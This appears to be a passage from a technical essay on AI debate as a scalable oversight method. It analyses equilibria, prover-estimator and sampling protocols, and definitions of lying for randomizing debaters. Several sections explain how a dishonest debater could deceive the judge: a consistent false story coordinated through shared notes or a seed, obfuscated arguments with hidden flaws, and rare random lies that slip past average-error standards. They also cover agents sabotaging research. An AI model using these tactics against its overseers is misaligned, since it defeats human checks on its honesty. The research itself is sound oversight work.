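If her copies use the same probabilities independently, without the shared source of chance, they contradict each other 41 percent of the time, and she can count on winning only 39 percent of the time. Always telling the truth guarantees her 60 percent, more than any other independent probabilities do.

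This still isn't an equilibrium. If Alice always told the truth, Bob would always prepare against the truth, and she could then win every debate by having both copies lie. Training that rewarded her for exploiting the current Bob might therefore bring the lies back. Honesty would be stable if preparation gave Bob no advantage against the truth, because Alice would then win every time by telling it.

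Barnes and colleagues expected this kind of instability. Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its other copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They thought the resulting game had no equilibria, and gave the simplified example of two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies, and a team loses unless both members play the same move, but they can't coordinate in secret.

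A short calculation confirms this for their example. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The game treats the teams alike, so an equilibrium would have to guarantee each of them at least 0 on average. Consider a team's average score against three opponents who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. When the teammates choose the same move, their wins and losses cancel, so the average is minus the probability that they choose different moves. To guarantee 0 they must always match, but players who randomize independently can do this only by always playing the same move, which the opponents can then beat every time. The calculation doesn't show whether a full debate has an equilibrium, because rock-paper-scissors has no true answer that beats all the others.

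Honest copies can disagree too. A reader of *Writeup* pointed out that a debater could ask a question so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently. If an honest debater gives an odd answer 5 percent of the time, ten questions produce at least one odd answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the opponent may show the judge only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would make it easier to tell an occasional slip from a changing story.

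### A liar with one story

Alice can avoid contradicting herself by settling on one false story before the system copies her. If she writes it in private notes that the copies inherit, they will all tell it. A shared seed, a number from which every copy computes the same "random" choices, works the same way. In the game with two accounts, a seed hidden from Bob would let Alice go back to lying 2/7 of the time without contradicting herself.

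A designer could remove the notes and give each copy fresh randomness. This would stop Alice from coordinating a story she had drawn at random for that debate, but not from telling a lie she had learned in training to always tell. Removing the notes could also hurt an honest debater, who might have used them to record exactly what an ambiguous phrase meant.

Barnes and colleagues want dishonest debaters to commit to a story so that Bob can learn its details through questioning and attack the part that is false. The copies' answers reveal the story even if the seed is hidden, but Bob still has to be able to find the false part.

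Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes. Alice, the dishonest debater, denies this by picking some number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but Bob may be unable to tell which without factoring the number. Alice's copies can repeat both claims consistently for as long as he questions them.

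Barnes and Christiano doubt this particular argument would defeat debate, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But they found they could build arguments with similarly hidden flaws and no obvious sign of dishonesty for every physics question they had been studying. Cross-examination had made it harder for debaters to change their story, but they had no fix for a consistent story whose flaw neither debater could find.

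## Where proven debate protocols use randomness

The false argument about RSA-2048 is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning that both debaters know it contains an error but neither has the computing power to find it. Such arguments have shaped the design of debate protocols since 2020, and several newer protocols use randomness to deal with them.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a similar example based on the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that a 200-digit product of two large random primes is itself prime. She only has to rule out factors up to its square root, so she divides the numbers up to that point into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob runs Miller–Rabin and knows that one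 of the ten claims is false, but not which one. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges, and they continue until they reach a single number that the judge can test. If Bob picks at random, his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so Alice will almost certainly win even though she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Bob could follow the error in the prime-counting debate because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here he can only guess, so even though he isn't lying when he chooses at random, his choices almost never expose his opponent's lies.

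Debaters with unlimited computing power would not have this problem and, as in the 2018 theorem, wouldn't need chance. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits of the question and transcript a judge has to read with such debaters. One debater writes out every step of the judge's calculation, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the question's length, and the paper's estimate is around 20 for a million-bit question.

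Letting this judge choose at random which bits to read would hardly help. If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits, or about 17 when *n* is a million. For every bit, there are two questions that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single transcript that fits both, so a judge who skips that bit can't tell the two questions apart.

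### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by covering only questions whose answers a person could verify by reading a complete written argument of polynomial length, however tedious. Alice has to write out that argument, and Bob can then redo each step and find one that is wrong. She can't use the argument about ranges, because writing out every range down to single numbers would take about 10¹⁰⁰ lines.

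The honest side has a single efficient strategy that wins more than half the time against every opponent, including those with unlimited computing power. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the honest side would win every time, and neither debater would need to randomize. Alice would write out her reasoning, Bob would name a step, and the judge would check it. The rules require Bob to name a mistake even if there is none, so he has to accuse a truthful Alice falsely. Letting him ask for a check without claiming a mistake would avoid this, as in the prime-counting debate.

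Human judgments vary, and the stochastic version of the protocol allows for this. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step in answering is to discard any study with a clear flaw. Three-quarters of people might see such a flaw in a particular study, and the rest might not.

1. Alice states the probability that a person would see a flaw, here 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, which it should draw uniformly at random, without seeing the other's number.
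3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.4 and 0.85 give 0.25.
4. If the result is at most 0.75, the step's answer is "flawed", and otherwise it is "not flawed". The debate moves on to the next step.
5. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects many human answers and compares them with her figure.

If Alice drew the number alone, she could state an accurate 0.75 and still make the answer "not flawed" whenever that suited her. Adding Bob's number prevents this. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is also uniformly random, so each debater can keep the draw fair without trusting its opponent. Each debater must choose without seeing the other's number. If Bob knew that Alice had chosen 0.4, he could choose 0.5, and the total of 0.9 would force the answer he wanted. The protocol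 therefore gets the numbers from separate copies of the debaters, as in cross-examination.

An honest debater's random number makes no claim about the world, so it is not a lie. The resulting answer doesn't deceive anyone either, because both sides know that it came from a draw, even though one time in four it will record "not flawed" for a study that most people would reject. A version of the theorem that the team checked by computer, in the proof language Lean 4, replaces the two numbers with an outside source of randomness. The debaters contribute to the draw only because they may not have an outside source they both trust.

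The theorem assumes that the plan reaches the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. The honest side then wins at least three-fifths of debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this figure. When Bob stops a debate, the number of human answers the judge needs grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. With the constants used in the proof, the judge needs about 20 million answers even when *K* is 1, so the theorem shows how the number grows but doesn't give a practical estimate of it.

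Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of work. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works.

### Betting on the direction of an error

In prover-estimator debate, as in the short debates of 2018, the debaters examine only one branch of the argument. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and bets on whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

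In the composite number example, now with 100 ranges instead of ten, Bob says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each range has a 99 percent chance of containing none. If Alice picks a range blindly and bets that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

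Bob has to give probabilities for the ranges jointly. If he treated the ranges as independent, the probability that none of the 100 contained a factor would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which would contradict his certainty that the number is composite.

#### The payoff rule

Alice breaks up a claim at *d* levels, and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. She receives a reward at each level and a final reward, and Bob receives the negative of each. With *r* = 1/ρ, Alice's rewards are as follows.

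```
opening:       r^(d+1)  if a draw from Bob's first estimate matches Alice's answer
level k:       r^k × b × (c − p)
final check:         b × (h − p)
```

Here *p* is the probability Bob has already given for the current claim, and *b* is Alice's bet, which is +1 if she thinks *p* is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The protocol then uses Bob's new probabilities to draw a true or false value for each subclaim, and *c* is 1 if those values support the current claim and 0 if they don't. *h* is the human's verdict at the end. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level so that later gains can outweigh earlier losses.

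Neither debater makes the draws. The protocol requires "trusted randomness" from outside, so Bob states probabilities but doesn't act on them at random.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for small ε, errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. Suppose ρ is 2, the debate has one level, and Alice is defending a true claim with subclaims whose answers she knows. If Bob honestly puts the claim's probability at 1, she earns ¼. If he says 0.4, her average opening reward falls to 0.1, and she bets that his number is too low. Bob then has two main options.

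- He gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims. They support the claim with certainty, so Alice gains ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.
- He keeps his story consistent, so that the subclaims support the claim only 40 percent of the time. Alice gains nothing at this level. But since the argument is 2-stable, at least one subclaim's probability must be wrong by 0.3 or more. She pursues that subclaim and gains at least 0.3 at the final check.

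She ends with at least 0.4 either way, compared with 0.25 when Bob was honest.

#### What the correction changed

The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors on the July 2026 version. The corrected definition concerns the *marginal* (overall) probability of each subclaim, instead of its *conditional* probability given how the earlier subclaims turned out.

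In an invented example, Alice claims that most of 99 studies support some conclusion, and in fact all of them do. Bob says there is a 10 percent chance that all 99 fail together and a 90 percent chance that none does. His marginal probability for each study is wrong by only 0.1. But his probability that the second study supports the conclusion, given that the first fails, is 0 when it should be 1. A definition limited to small errors in the conditional probabilities excludes Bob's estimate. Under the estimates it includes, the chance that 50 studies fail is practically zero, so the argument looks almost perfectly stable.

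Bob's estimate nevertheless lowers the probability of the conclusion by 0.1, and he could lower it further. If he said that a random group of 50 studies fails with probability 0.198, his estimate for each study would still be off by only 0.1, but his estimate for the conclusion would be off by 0.198. Under the corrected definition, ρ for this argument is therefore 99/50, or 1.98.

If the conclusion required all 99 studies to hold, Bob could pick one at random and make only that one fail, and ρ would be 99. Most mathematical proofs have this form, since one wrong step ruins them. Alice can therefore lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false claim, so the protocol errs toward rejecting arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could leave claims that depend on every step to a proof checker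 and use debate for the rest.

The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in the argument she uses to defend the truth. It doesn't cover cases where she knows that an answer is right but can't break the reasoning into pieces she can answer. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol. In a comment on the announcement, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this kind.

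#### How often Alice answers correctly

The main result is that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small tolerance. The theorem assumes that questions without a stable argument for the correct answer are rare enough for honesty to earn her at least *w*(1 − 2ε) on average. Here *w* = 1/ρ^(*d*+1) is what an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob for a correct answer with a stable argument.

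Now suppose she gives a wrong answer to a fraction γ of the questions. Bob has a reply that holds her average to *w*(1 − γ) + η, where η is a small error. In an approximate equilibrium, each debater may also fall short of its best payoff by a small amount α. She wouldn't choose this strategy if honesty earned her much more, so

```
w(1 − 2ε) − α  ≤  w(1 − γ) + η + α

γ  ≤  2ε + (η + 2α)/w  <  2ε + ε + 2ε  =  5ε
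```

The last step requires η to equal ε*w* and α to be smaller than that. If ε is 1 percent, Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly. But the payoff differences between right and wrong answers are tiny. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, *w* is 1/4096, so training would have to bring both debaters within about 2.4 millionths of a point of their best payoffs.

The theorem limits how much computing power Bob needs relative to Alice, but the limit contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. It comes from keeping track of every combination of true and false subclaims. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by adjusting them until no simple test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this construction,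 but it shows that a suitable Bob exists.

#### Whether the honest debaters lie

An honest Alice doesn't need to randomize. She gives the true answer, breaks it into true subclaims and pursues the one where Bob is most wrong. In the proof, she always bets that Bob's probability for a true claim is too low, even if he has put it at 100 percent. In that case she is alleging an error that doesn't exist, but she could bet 0 instead without lowering her payoff.

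Bob's probabilities are honest if they match what he believes, but the theorem requires only that Alice can't tell them from the truth. If Bob had secretly factored the number, he could still say that each of the 100 ranges has a 1 percent chance of containing the factor. That would misstate what he knows, but an Alice who couldn't factor the number would still gain nothing on average.

### One estimator for every prover

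For every prover, some estimator can keep her payoff low, but different provers may require different estimators. Similarly, in matching pennies, Odd has a winning reply to heads and a winning reply to tails, but no single choice that beats both.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves only this weaker guarantee because of how it constructs Bob. The subclaims he sees at the second level depend on how a particular Alice broke up the question at the first. The proof fits his probabilities to those subclaims, so the probabilities may be badly wrong for an Alice who breaks up questions differently. The honest Alice's strategy, by contrast, works against every Bob. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

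It is less clear whether the bound covers an Alice who randomizes. The paper defines strategies as deterministic functions, and the proof in its appendix starts by fixing one. A bound for each deterministic prover doesn't automatically extend to mixtures, just as Odd can beat any fixed choice by Even but can't count on winning once Even tosses the penny in secret. Any claim about a randomizing prover is therefore an inference from the proof.

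The extension seems plausible if Alice makes a fresh random choice at each move, as language models do. The tests in the proof compare averages, and Bob could average over her choices by running her strategy several times. The extension would be harder if Alice secretly drew a complete plan at the start, because Bob would have to work out from her early moves which plans remain likely before he could predict her later ones. Kuhn's theorem guarantees an equivalent strategy with fresh choices if she has perfect recall, but finding its probabilities could take much more computation than Bob is allowed.

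If the bound did cover every mixed strategy, the minimax theorem would supply the single estimator. Alice's adjusted payoff is her payoff minus *w* for each question she answers correctly. For each of her mixed strategies, Bob would have a reply that kept this adjusted payoff to at most η. Because the game has finitely many strategies, the minimax theorem implies that he would also have one mixed strategy that kept it to at most η against all of hers. To play that strategy, he would secretly draw one of several ways of assigning probabilities before each debate. Some of those might not match his beliefs, so this stronger guarantee could require an estimator who misreports at random.

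### Drawing a subclaim to check

Li and colleagues give the random choice back to Bob, who now draws a subclaim for inspection. This yields one strategy that works against all opponents. Their protocol covers the same kind of stable argument as prover-estimator debate, with a simpler structure.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. A rule that everyone has agreed on must derive her claim from these answers, or she loses.
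3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim. After *d* levels, a human checks the one answer that remains.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 60 papers on some topic support a modeling assumption, and she names 40 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 30 papers support it, so at least 10 of her 40 don't. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one that doesn't support it. Li and colleagues do the same calculation with fractions of all the papers. Alice names two-thirds of them and must be wrong about at least one-sixth, so Bob's chance is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

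If she claimed only 31 of the 60 papers, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have a 1 in 31 chance of finding it. With ρ set at 4, she would lose at step 3 without anyone checking the papers.

#### Where the probabilities come from

Bob finds his probabilities by solving a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization problem. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose errors would together overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings, he chooses one with the smallest total. That total is the argument's sensitivity, and dividing each weight by it gives the probability of drawing that subclaim.

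If Alice's conclusion rests on 40 papers and errors in any 10 could overturn it, each paper gets a weight of 1/10. The weights add up to 4, so Bob checks each paper with probability 1/40. If the conclusion also depends on one dataset being genuine, the dataset gets a weight of 1 because it could overturn the conclusion by itself. The total rises to 5, and Bob checks the dataset with probability 1/5 and each paper with probability 1/50. He then has at least a 1/5 chance of catching any set of errors that overturns the conclusion. Choosing uniformly among the 41 subclaims would give him only a 1/41 chance of catching a false dataset.

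This total is the same ρ that measures stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. Complexity theorists call it *fractional block sensitivity*.

#### Why Bob has to be unpredictable

If Bob always checked the first paper on the list, Alice could tell the truth about that one and lie about ten others. Any rule she could predict would fail in the same way. Bob therefore has to make his random draw after she has committed to her answers, or at least keep it secret until then.

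A lying Alice can also benefit from randomizing. Suppose Bob can't tell which of her 40 claims are false. If she chooses ten papers at random to lie about, he has a ¼ chance of finding a false claim whichever paper he picks. She can keep his chance from exceeding ¼, and he can guarantee at least ¼, so ¼ is the value of their contest. The linear program has a dual, whose solution describes her best random choice of lies, and the two programs always have the same optimum. This equality is used here in place of the minimax theorem.

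Only Alice's random choice involves lying. Bob picks a subclaim to inspect without alleging that it is false, so none of his possible choices is a lie. If he objects that an argument is too sensitive, anyone can check his calculation. Bob randomizes because he may not know which paper Alice has misreported. If he knew, as the 2018 protocol assumed, he could choose that one. Alice doesn't randomize when she is defending the truth with a stable argument.

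The argument about prime factors fails under these rules. With ten ranges, one error can overturn the conclusion, so its sensitivity is 10, and Alice loses if the limit is 4. She could pass the test by dividing the numbers into only two ranges at a time, but she would then need about 330 levels, far more than a practical protocol would allow. An honest Alice would also lose if she used this method to show that a real prime has no factors, so she would need a different argument.

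#### The cost of repetition

If Alice's current claim is false, Bob draws another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so the error reaches the final check with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, and Bob usually misses the lie in a single debate. If the debate is repeated 442 times with fresh draws, the chance that Bob misses a false opening claim every time is below 1 in 1,000, however Alice plays. Each debate needs one human judgment, so this takes 442 judgments, compared with 60³, or 216,000, to check everything.

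In general, about ρ^*d* × log *n* repetitions make the chance of a miss negligible, where *n* is the length of the question. The logarithm grows slowly, so the number of levels, *d*, matters much more. Going from three levels to six raises the 64 in this example to 4,096.

#### What "dominant strategy" means here

Li and colleagues call honest play a *dominant strategy* for both debaters. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. When Alice has a true claim and a stable argument, honest play meets this standard because it always wins.

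Bob's strategy doesn't quite meet that condition in a single debate. If Alice always misreported the same ten papers and Bob knew this, he could catch her every time by choosing one of them, while the prescribed random draw would catch her one time in four. Li and colleagues prove that the prescribed strategy has a guaranteed minimum chance of catching a false opening claim, whatever Alice does. After enough repetitions that chance is close to 1, so no other strategy could do noticeably better against such a claim.

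The guarantee also covers an Alice who randomizes, because a strategy that catches every deterministic liar with probability at least 1/64 catches any mixture of them with at least that probability. It applies to each question separately, whereas the 1 − 5ε result is an average, so all of Alice's wrong answers could fall on one topic. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when the right strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's.

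#### A matching lower bound

No protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for individual verdicts could do much better with the same arguments. Li and colleagues combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it the whole tree of subclaims, and let it choose each check based on the earlier ones. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and every final question is different, a checker that is wrong with probability at most δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^*d* verdicts. For ρ = 4, three levels and 90 percent reliability, this means at least 52 verdicts. The sampling protocol reaches the same reliability with 147 repetitions, about three times the minimum.

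The proof reverses the reasoning behind Bob's draw. No matter how the checker spreads its checks, some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion receives few of them. In the example with 60 papers, if the checker looks at one paper, there is a group of ten among Alice's 40 with at most a ¼ chance of including it. The checker would usually miss false answers about those ten.

The bound counts both the verdicts Bob predicts and those he requests from the judge. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the example with one question to the judge, but Bob would first have to work through all 216,000 final subclaims. To reduce the combined effort below the bound, a protocol would have to use some regularity in human judgment that makes one verdict evidence about others.

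## Whether a mixed equilibrium counts as honest

In the sampling protocol, Bob plays optimally by choosing at random which claim to inspect. In the one-card game, Alice plays optimally by randomizing whether to assert something false. Whether a randomizing debater is honest depends on which of at least four standards is applied.

1. *Honest support*: no plan that the debater might draw contains a lie.
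2. *True outcomes*: the winning answer is true however the draws turn out.
3. *Small average error*: the winning answer is close to the truth on average, over all questions and draws.
4. *Reported uncertainty*: the debater states how sure it is, and does so truthfully.

A debate can meet the standard of a true outcome but fail the standard of having no lies in either debater's support. In the holiday debate, Alice's support includes the false objection that the passport won't arrive, but the true answer, Bali, still wins every time.

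### Worst-case and average error

Kovařík and Carey define two measures that correspond to true outcomes and small average error. Let τ be the distance between the winning answer and the truth, *w* the state of the world and *t* a complete exchange that the equilibrium strategies could produce. A debate is *ε-truth promoting* in the worst case, or in expectation, if every equilibrium satisfies

```
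worst case:       largest τ over all w and t   ≤  ε
in expectation:   average τ over all w and t   ≤  ε
```

If answers are simply right or wrong, τ is 0 or 1, and its average is the probability that a false answer wins. An equilibrium in which a false answer wins one debate in a million has an average error of one millionth. Its worst-case error is 1, the same as if the false answer always won, so a debater doesn't reduce the worst-case error by lying only rarely.

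Both measures cover every equilibrium, so a debate fails if it has even one bad equilibrium. If the judge is equally likely to accept the truth or a particular lie, always telling the truth and always telling that lie are both optimal. The debate then fails even in expectation, although honest debaters would have no reason to change strategy.

The two measures can also differ when nobody randomizes. Take the earlier question whose answer is yes only if all five features are present, and let yes be 1 and no be 0. In 31 of the 32 equally likely cases, some feature is missing and a debater can reveal this, so the optimal answer is 0, which is correct. In the remaining case, the optimal answer is ¼ and the error is ¾. The average error is only about 0.02, but the debate is badly wrong whenever the answer is yes.

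The table applies the four standards to three of the earlier games. It uses the version of the speaking-order game in which the last speaker lies three times in four, and the one-card game with a stake of 1.

| | Honest support | True outcomes | Average error | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known speaking order | no | no | 54% of winning answers are false | no |
| One-card game | no | no | a false claim wins in 1 debate in 18 | no |
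| Sampling protocol | yes | yes, if the truth has a stable argument | zero under the same condition | nothing to report |

Only the sampling protocol has honest support, because Bob asks for an inspection without asserting anything. Its outcomes are true because an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. If she sometimes gave a false answer and still always won, Bob could do better by switching to the prescribed random draw, which would sometimes catch her, so this can't be an equilibrium. The zero in the table holds only at exact equilibrium, since the penalty for a false answer in a single debate may be very small.

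### What an average leaves open

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adopts a version of the average standard. It defines honesty as "outputting correct answers" and allows mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases. An equilibrium in which debaters occasionally lie at random could meet this standard.

But as with near-optimal play, an average can hide errors concentrated on one topic. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, one of which is whether a drug is safe to release, and both have an average error rate of 0.1 percent. The first has a 0.1 percent chance of error on each question, including the one about the drug, while the second always gets the drug question wrong and the other 999 right.

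Repetition can also remove random errors, but not systematic ones. If the randomly wrong system answers the drug question three times independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. The systematically wrong system gives the same false answer all three times. The safety case sketch relies on repetition to check an AI agent's finished research papers. A checker debates each paper *n* times, and people use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate. A false paper with an independent ½ chance of passing each debate passes ten debates about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that exploits a fixed weakness in the judge passes all ten.

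Repeating a debate and taking the majority answer makes errors more likely if the debaters lie too often. In the speaking-order game, the winning answer is true in about 46 percent of debates, so the majority answer over many debates would almost always be false.

The sketch limits its argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Its example is an agent that does AI research in an offline data center, which the developers reset after each run. They can't tell which mistakes their reward signal misses, so the sketch assumes that each mistake is as harmful as possible. It then argues that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

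The error rate alone doesn't determine how likely this is. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, *Z* is 30 and the average error rate is 1 percent. If the agent errs independently at each action, it makes about ten errors per run and reaches 30 less than once in a million runs. If it instead randomizes once at the start of each run and misbehaves throughout 1 percent of runs, it reaches 30 in one run out of 100. Retraining during the run would stop this only if the judge noticed the bad actions. According to the sketch, resetting the data center is meant to keep runs separate, but copies of the same system might still coordinate.

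When one error is enough to cause disaster, *Z* is 1, and even a 1 percent rate of independent errors makes disaster almost certain over 1,000 actions. The sketch says that its argument fails in such settings. An agent that lies at random there would have to lie far less often than once in 1,000 actions, or not at all.

### Who lies when a strategy is mixed

Whether a strategy has honest support depends on what counts as a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Applying this to an AI debater assumes that it has something like beliefs and intentions. The definition also requires the speaker to believe the listener is a person, so a false statement to a judge that the debater knows to be another language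 model would not strictly be a lie. Some philosophers reject that condition, and it matters little here because the trained system will eventually answer people.

There is less agreement about what a mixed strategy describes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, discuss four interpretations and criticize most of them. In the speaking-order game, where Alice speaks last and tells the truth with probability 0.25, the interpretations lead to different conclusions about who lies.

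#### A deliberate coin toss

On the most literal interpretation of a mixed strategy, Alice uses a random device to choose her answer. If the device selects the false answer, she states something she believes is false and wants the judge to accept it, so she lies. Choosing at random doesn't change what she believes or intends when she speaks. When the device selects the true answer, she doesn't lie, although she was prepared to.

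Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this interpretation captures why people randomize. A tax authority audits at random because it wants taxpayers to know about the policy and change their behavior, so it cares which probabilities it uses. A player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the moves it randomizes over, so it has no such reason to prefer the equilibrium probabilities. A trained debater's probabilities could instead come from training, without the debater deciding to randomize.

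#### A population of debaters

The probabilities can also describe a population. Out of 1,000 versions of Alice, 250 might always tell the truth and 750 always lie. Osborne (2004) notes in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that such a steady state is equivalent to one in which each individual randomizes. If Bob meets a new version in each debate, he faces the same odds either way.

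The two cases differ for someone who keeps using the same version. A quarter of users would have a debater that never lies and the rest would have one that always lies, so the average across all users would not match what either group experiences.

The proportions might also drift. Osborne and Rubinstein call a strategy evolutionarily stable if any small group of newcomers playing something else does worse. The cyclic debate about the bridge closure has no stable mixture in this sense. If everyone else plays the equilibrium mixture, newcomers who always tell the same one of its lies also earn zero on average, so nothing drives them out.

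#### The opponent's uncertainty

On another interpretation, Alice picks an answer without randomizing, and 0.25 is the probability that Bob assigns to her telling the truth. The equilibrium is then a pair of beliefs, one held by each player, that make every move in the holder's own mixture a best reply. Neither player has to randomize or lie. If Alice believes Bob will tell the truth with probability 0.75, she expects to earn 0.15 whether she tells the truth or lies, so always telling the truth is consistent with the equilibrium.

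Osborne and Rubinstein object that this predicts very little because it allows any best reply. It also stops protecting honesty once Bob learns that Alice is always truthful and changes his strategy.

#### Small private differences

A player may look random only because others can't see its reasons. John Harsanyi's purification theorem formalizes this idea by showing that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which nobody randomizes but each player's payoff includes a small disturbance that only that player can see (Game Theory 101, *The Purification Theorem*).

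To see this in the speaking-order game, give each debater a private bonus for telling the truth, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.01 points. Each knows only its own bonus. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that Alice and Bob tell the truth. Alice tells the truth when her bonus exceeds what she would otherwise gain by lying, and Bob does the same:

```
Alice's cutoff:  0.2q − 0.6(1 − q)  =  0.8q − 0.6  =  0.01(1 − p)
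Bob's cutoff:    0.2(1 − p) − 0.6p  =  0.2 − 0.8p  =  0.01(1 − q)
```

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.247 and *q* ≈ 0.759. Alice tells the truth if her bonus is above about 0.0075 points, and Bob if his is above about 0.0024. As the bonuses shrink toward zero, *p* and *q* approach 0.25 and 0.75, their values in the original game.

Alice now has a definite reason for every choice. When she lies, it is because the truth would have earned her slightly less, so her lie fits the traditional definition as clearly as any other. For a language model, the private difference might come from a detail in the wording of the question. Osborne and Rubinstein consider such behavior fragile, giving the example of a manager whose decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, so that a change in the price of eggs could upset everyone's expectations.

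#### Whether bluffing is an exception

Some philosophers define lying in ways that might exclude a bluff. Thomas Carson holds that a liar has to guarantee, at least implicitly, that a statement is true. Two hardened negotiators who both expect false claims about their lowest price give no such guarantee, so by his definition they aren't lying. Hugo Grotius held that one can't lie to a person who has agreed to be told untruths. Don Fallis originally defined lying as requiring the speaker to believe that the ordinary norm against saying false things was in effect.

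These exceptions fit the one-card game poorly. Three-quarters of Alice's confident assertions are true, and her bluffs work only because Bob sometimes believes them. The negotiators, by contrast, routinely misstate their prices. Even if both debaters had agreed to a game of bluffing, the user who later relies on the answer did not agree to it.

### Stating a probability and asserting at random

A debater that thinks a bridge is 70 percent likely to be safe can say so. It could also say "the bridge is safe" in 70 percent of debates and "the bridge is unsafe" in the other 30 percent. Someone who read hundreds of these debates could work out the 70 percent, but an engineer who reads only one sees an unqualified claim. Suppose she would close the bridge unless it was at least 95 percent likely to be safe. If the debater states the probability, she closes the bridge, but if it randomizes, its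 claims lead her to keep the bridge open seven times in ten.

Random assertion is also less accurate than always asserting the likelier answer. If the debater's 70 percent estimate is right, the random assertions are correct 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 percent for the likelier answer.

Even if the engineer knew that the debater randomizes, she couldn't tell from its answer how confident it was. Suppose its confidence that a bridge is safe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and it says "safe" with exactly that probability. When it says "safe", the bridge is safe two times in three on average, so she would have to treat every such assertion as 67 percent reliable, whether the debater was 55 or 99 percent sure.

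Definitions of lying differ on whether the random assertions are lies. At 70 percent confidence, the debater may not fully believe either claim is false, so neither is clearly a lie on the traditional definition. Carson also counts statements the speaker believes are probably false as lies, which would include "unsafe". Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who are agnostic about a claim lie if they assert it without qualification. On her view, even "safe" could be a lie.

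Stating a probability can also be dishonest. In the exclusive-or debate, the debaters know the answer, so they can't honestly say ½, though an uninformed judge could. But in Kovařík and Carey's debates with independent evidence, the correct answer is itself a probability, so a debater who knows all the evidence can honestly report it.

Whether debaters report their uncertainty truthfully also depends on the scoring rule. Kovařík and Carey's payoff falls in proportion to the distance between a debater's answer and the judge's estimate, and they suggest studying other rules. Suppose the judge will end up certain that the bridge is safe with probability 0.7, and certain that it is unsafe otherwise, whatever the debaters say. A debater who reports *r* has an expected penalty of

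```
distance:           0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r       smallest at r = 1
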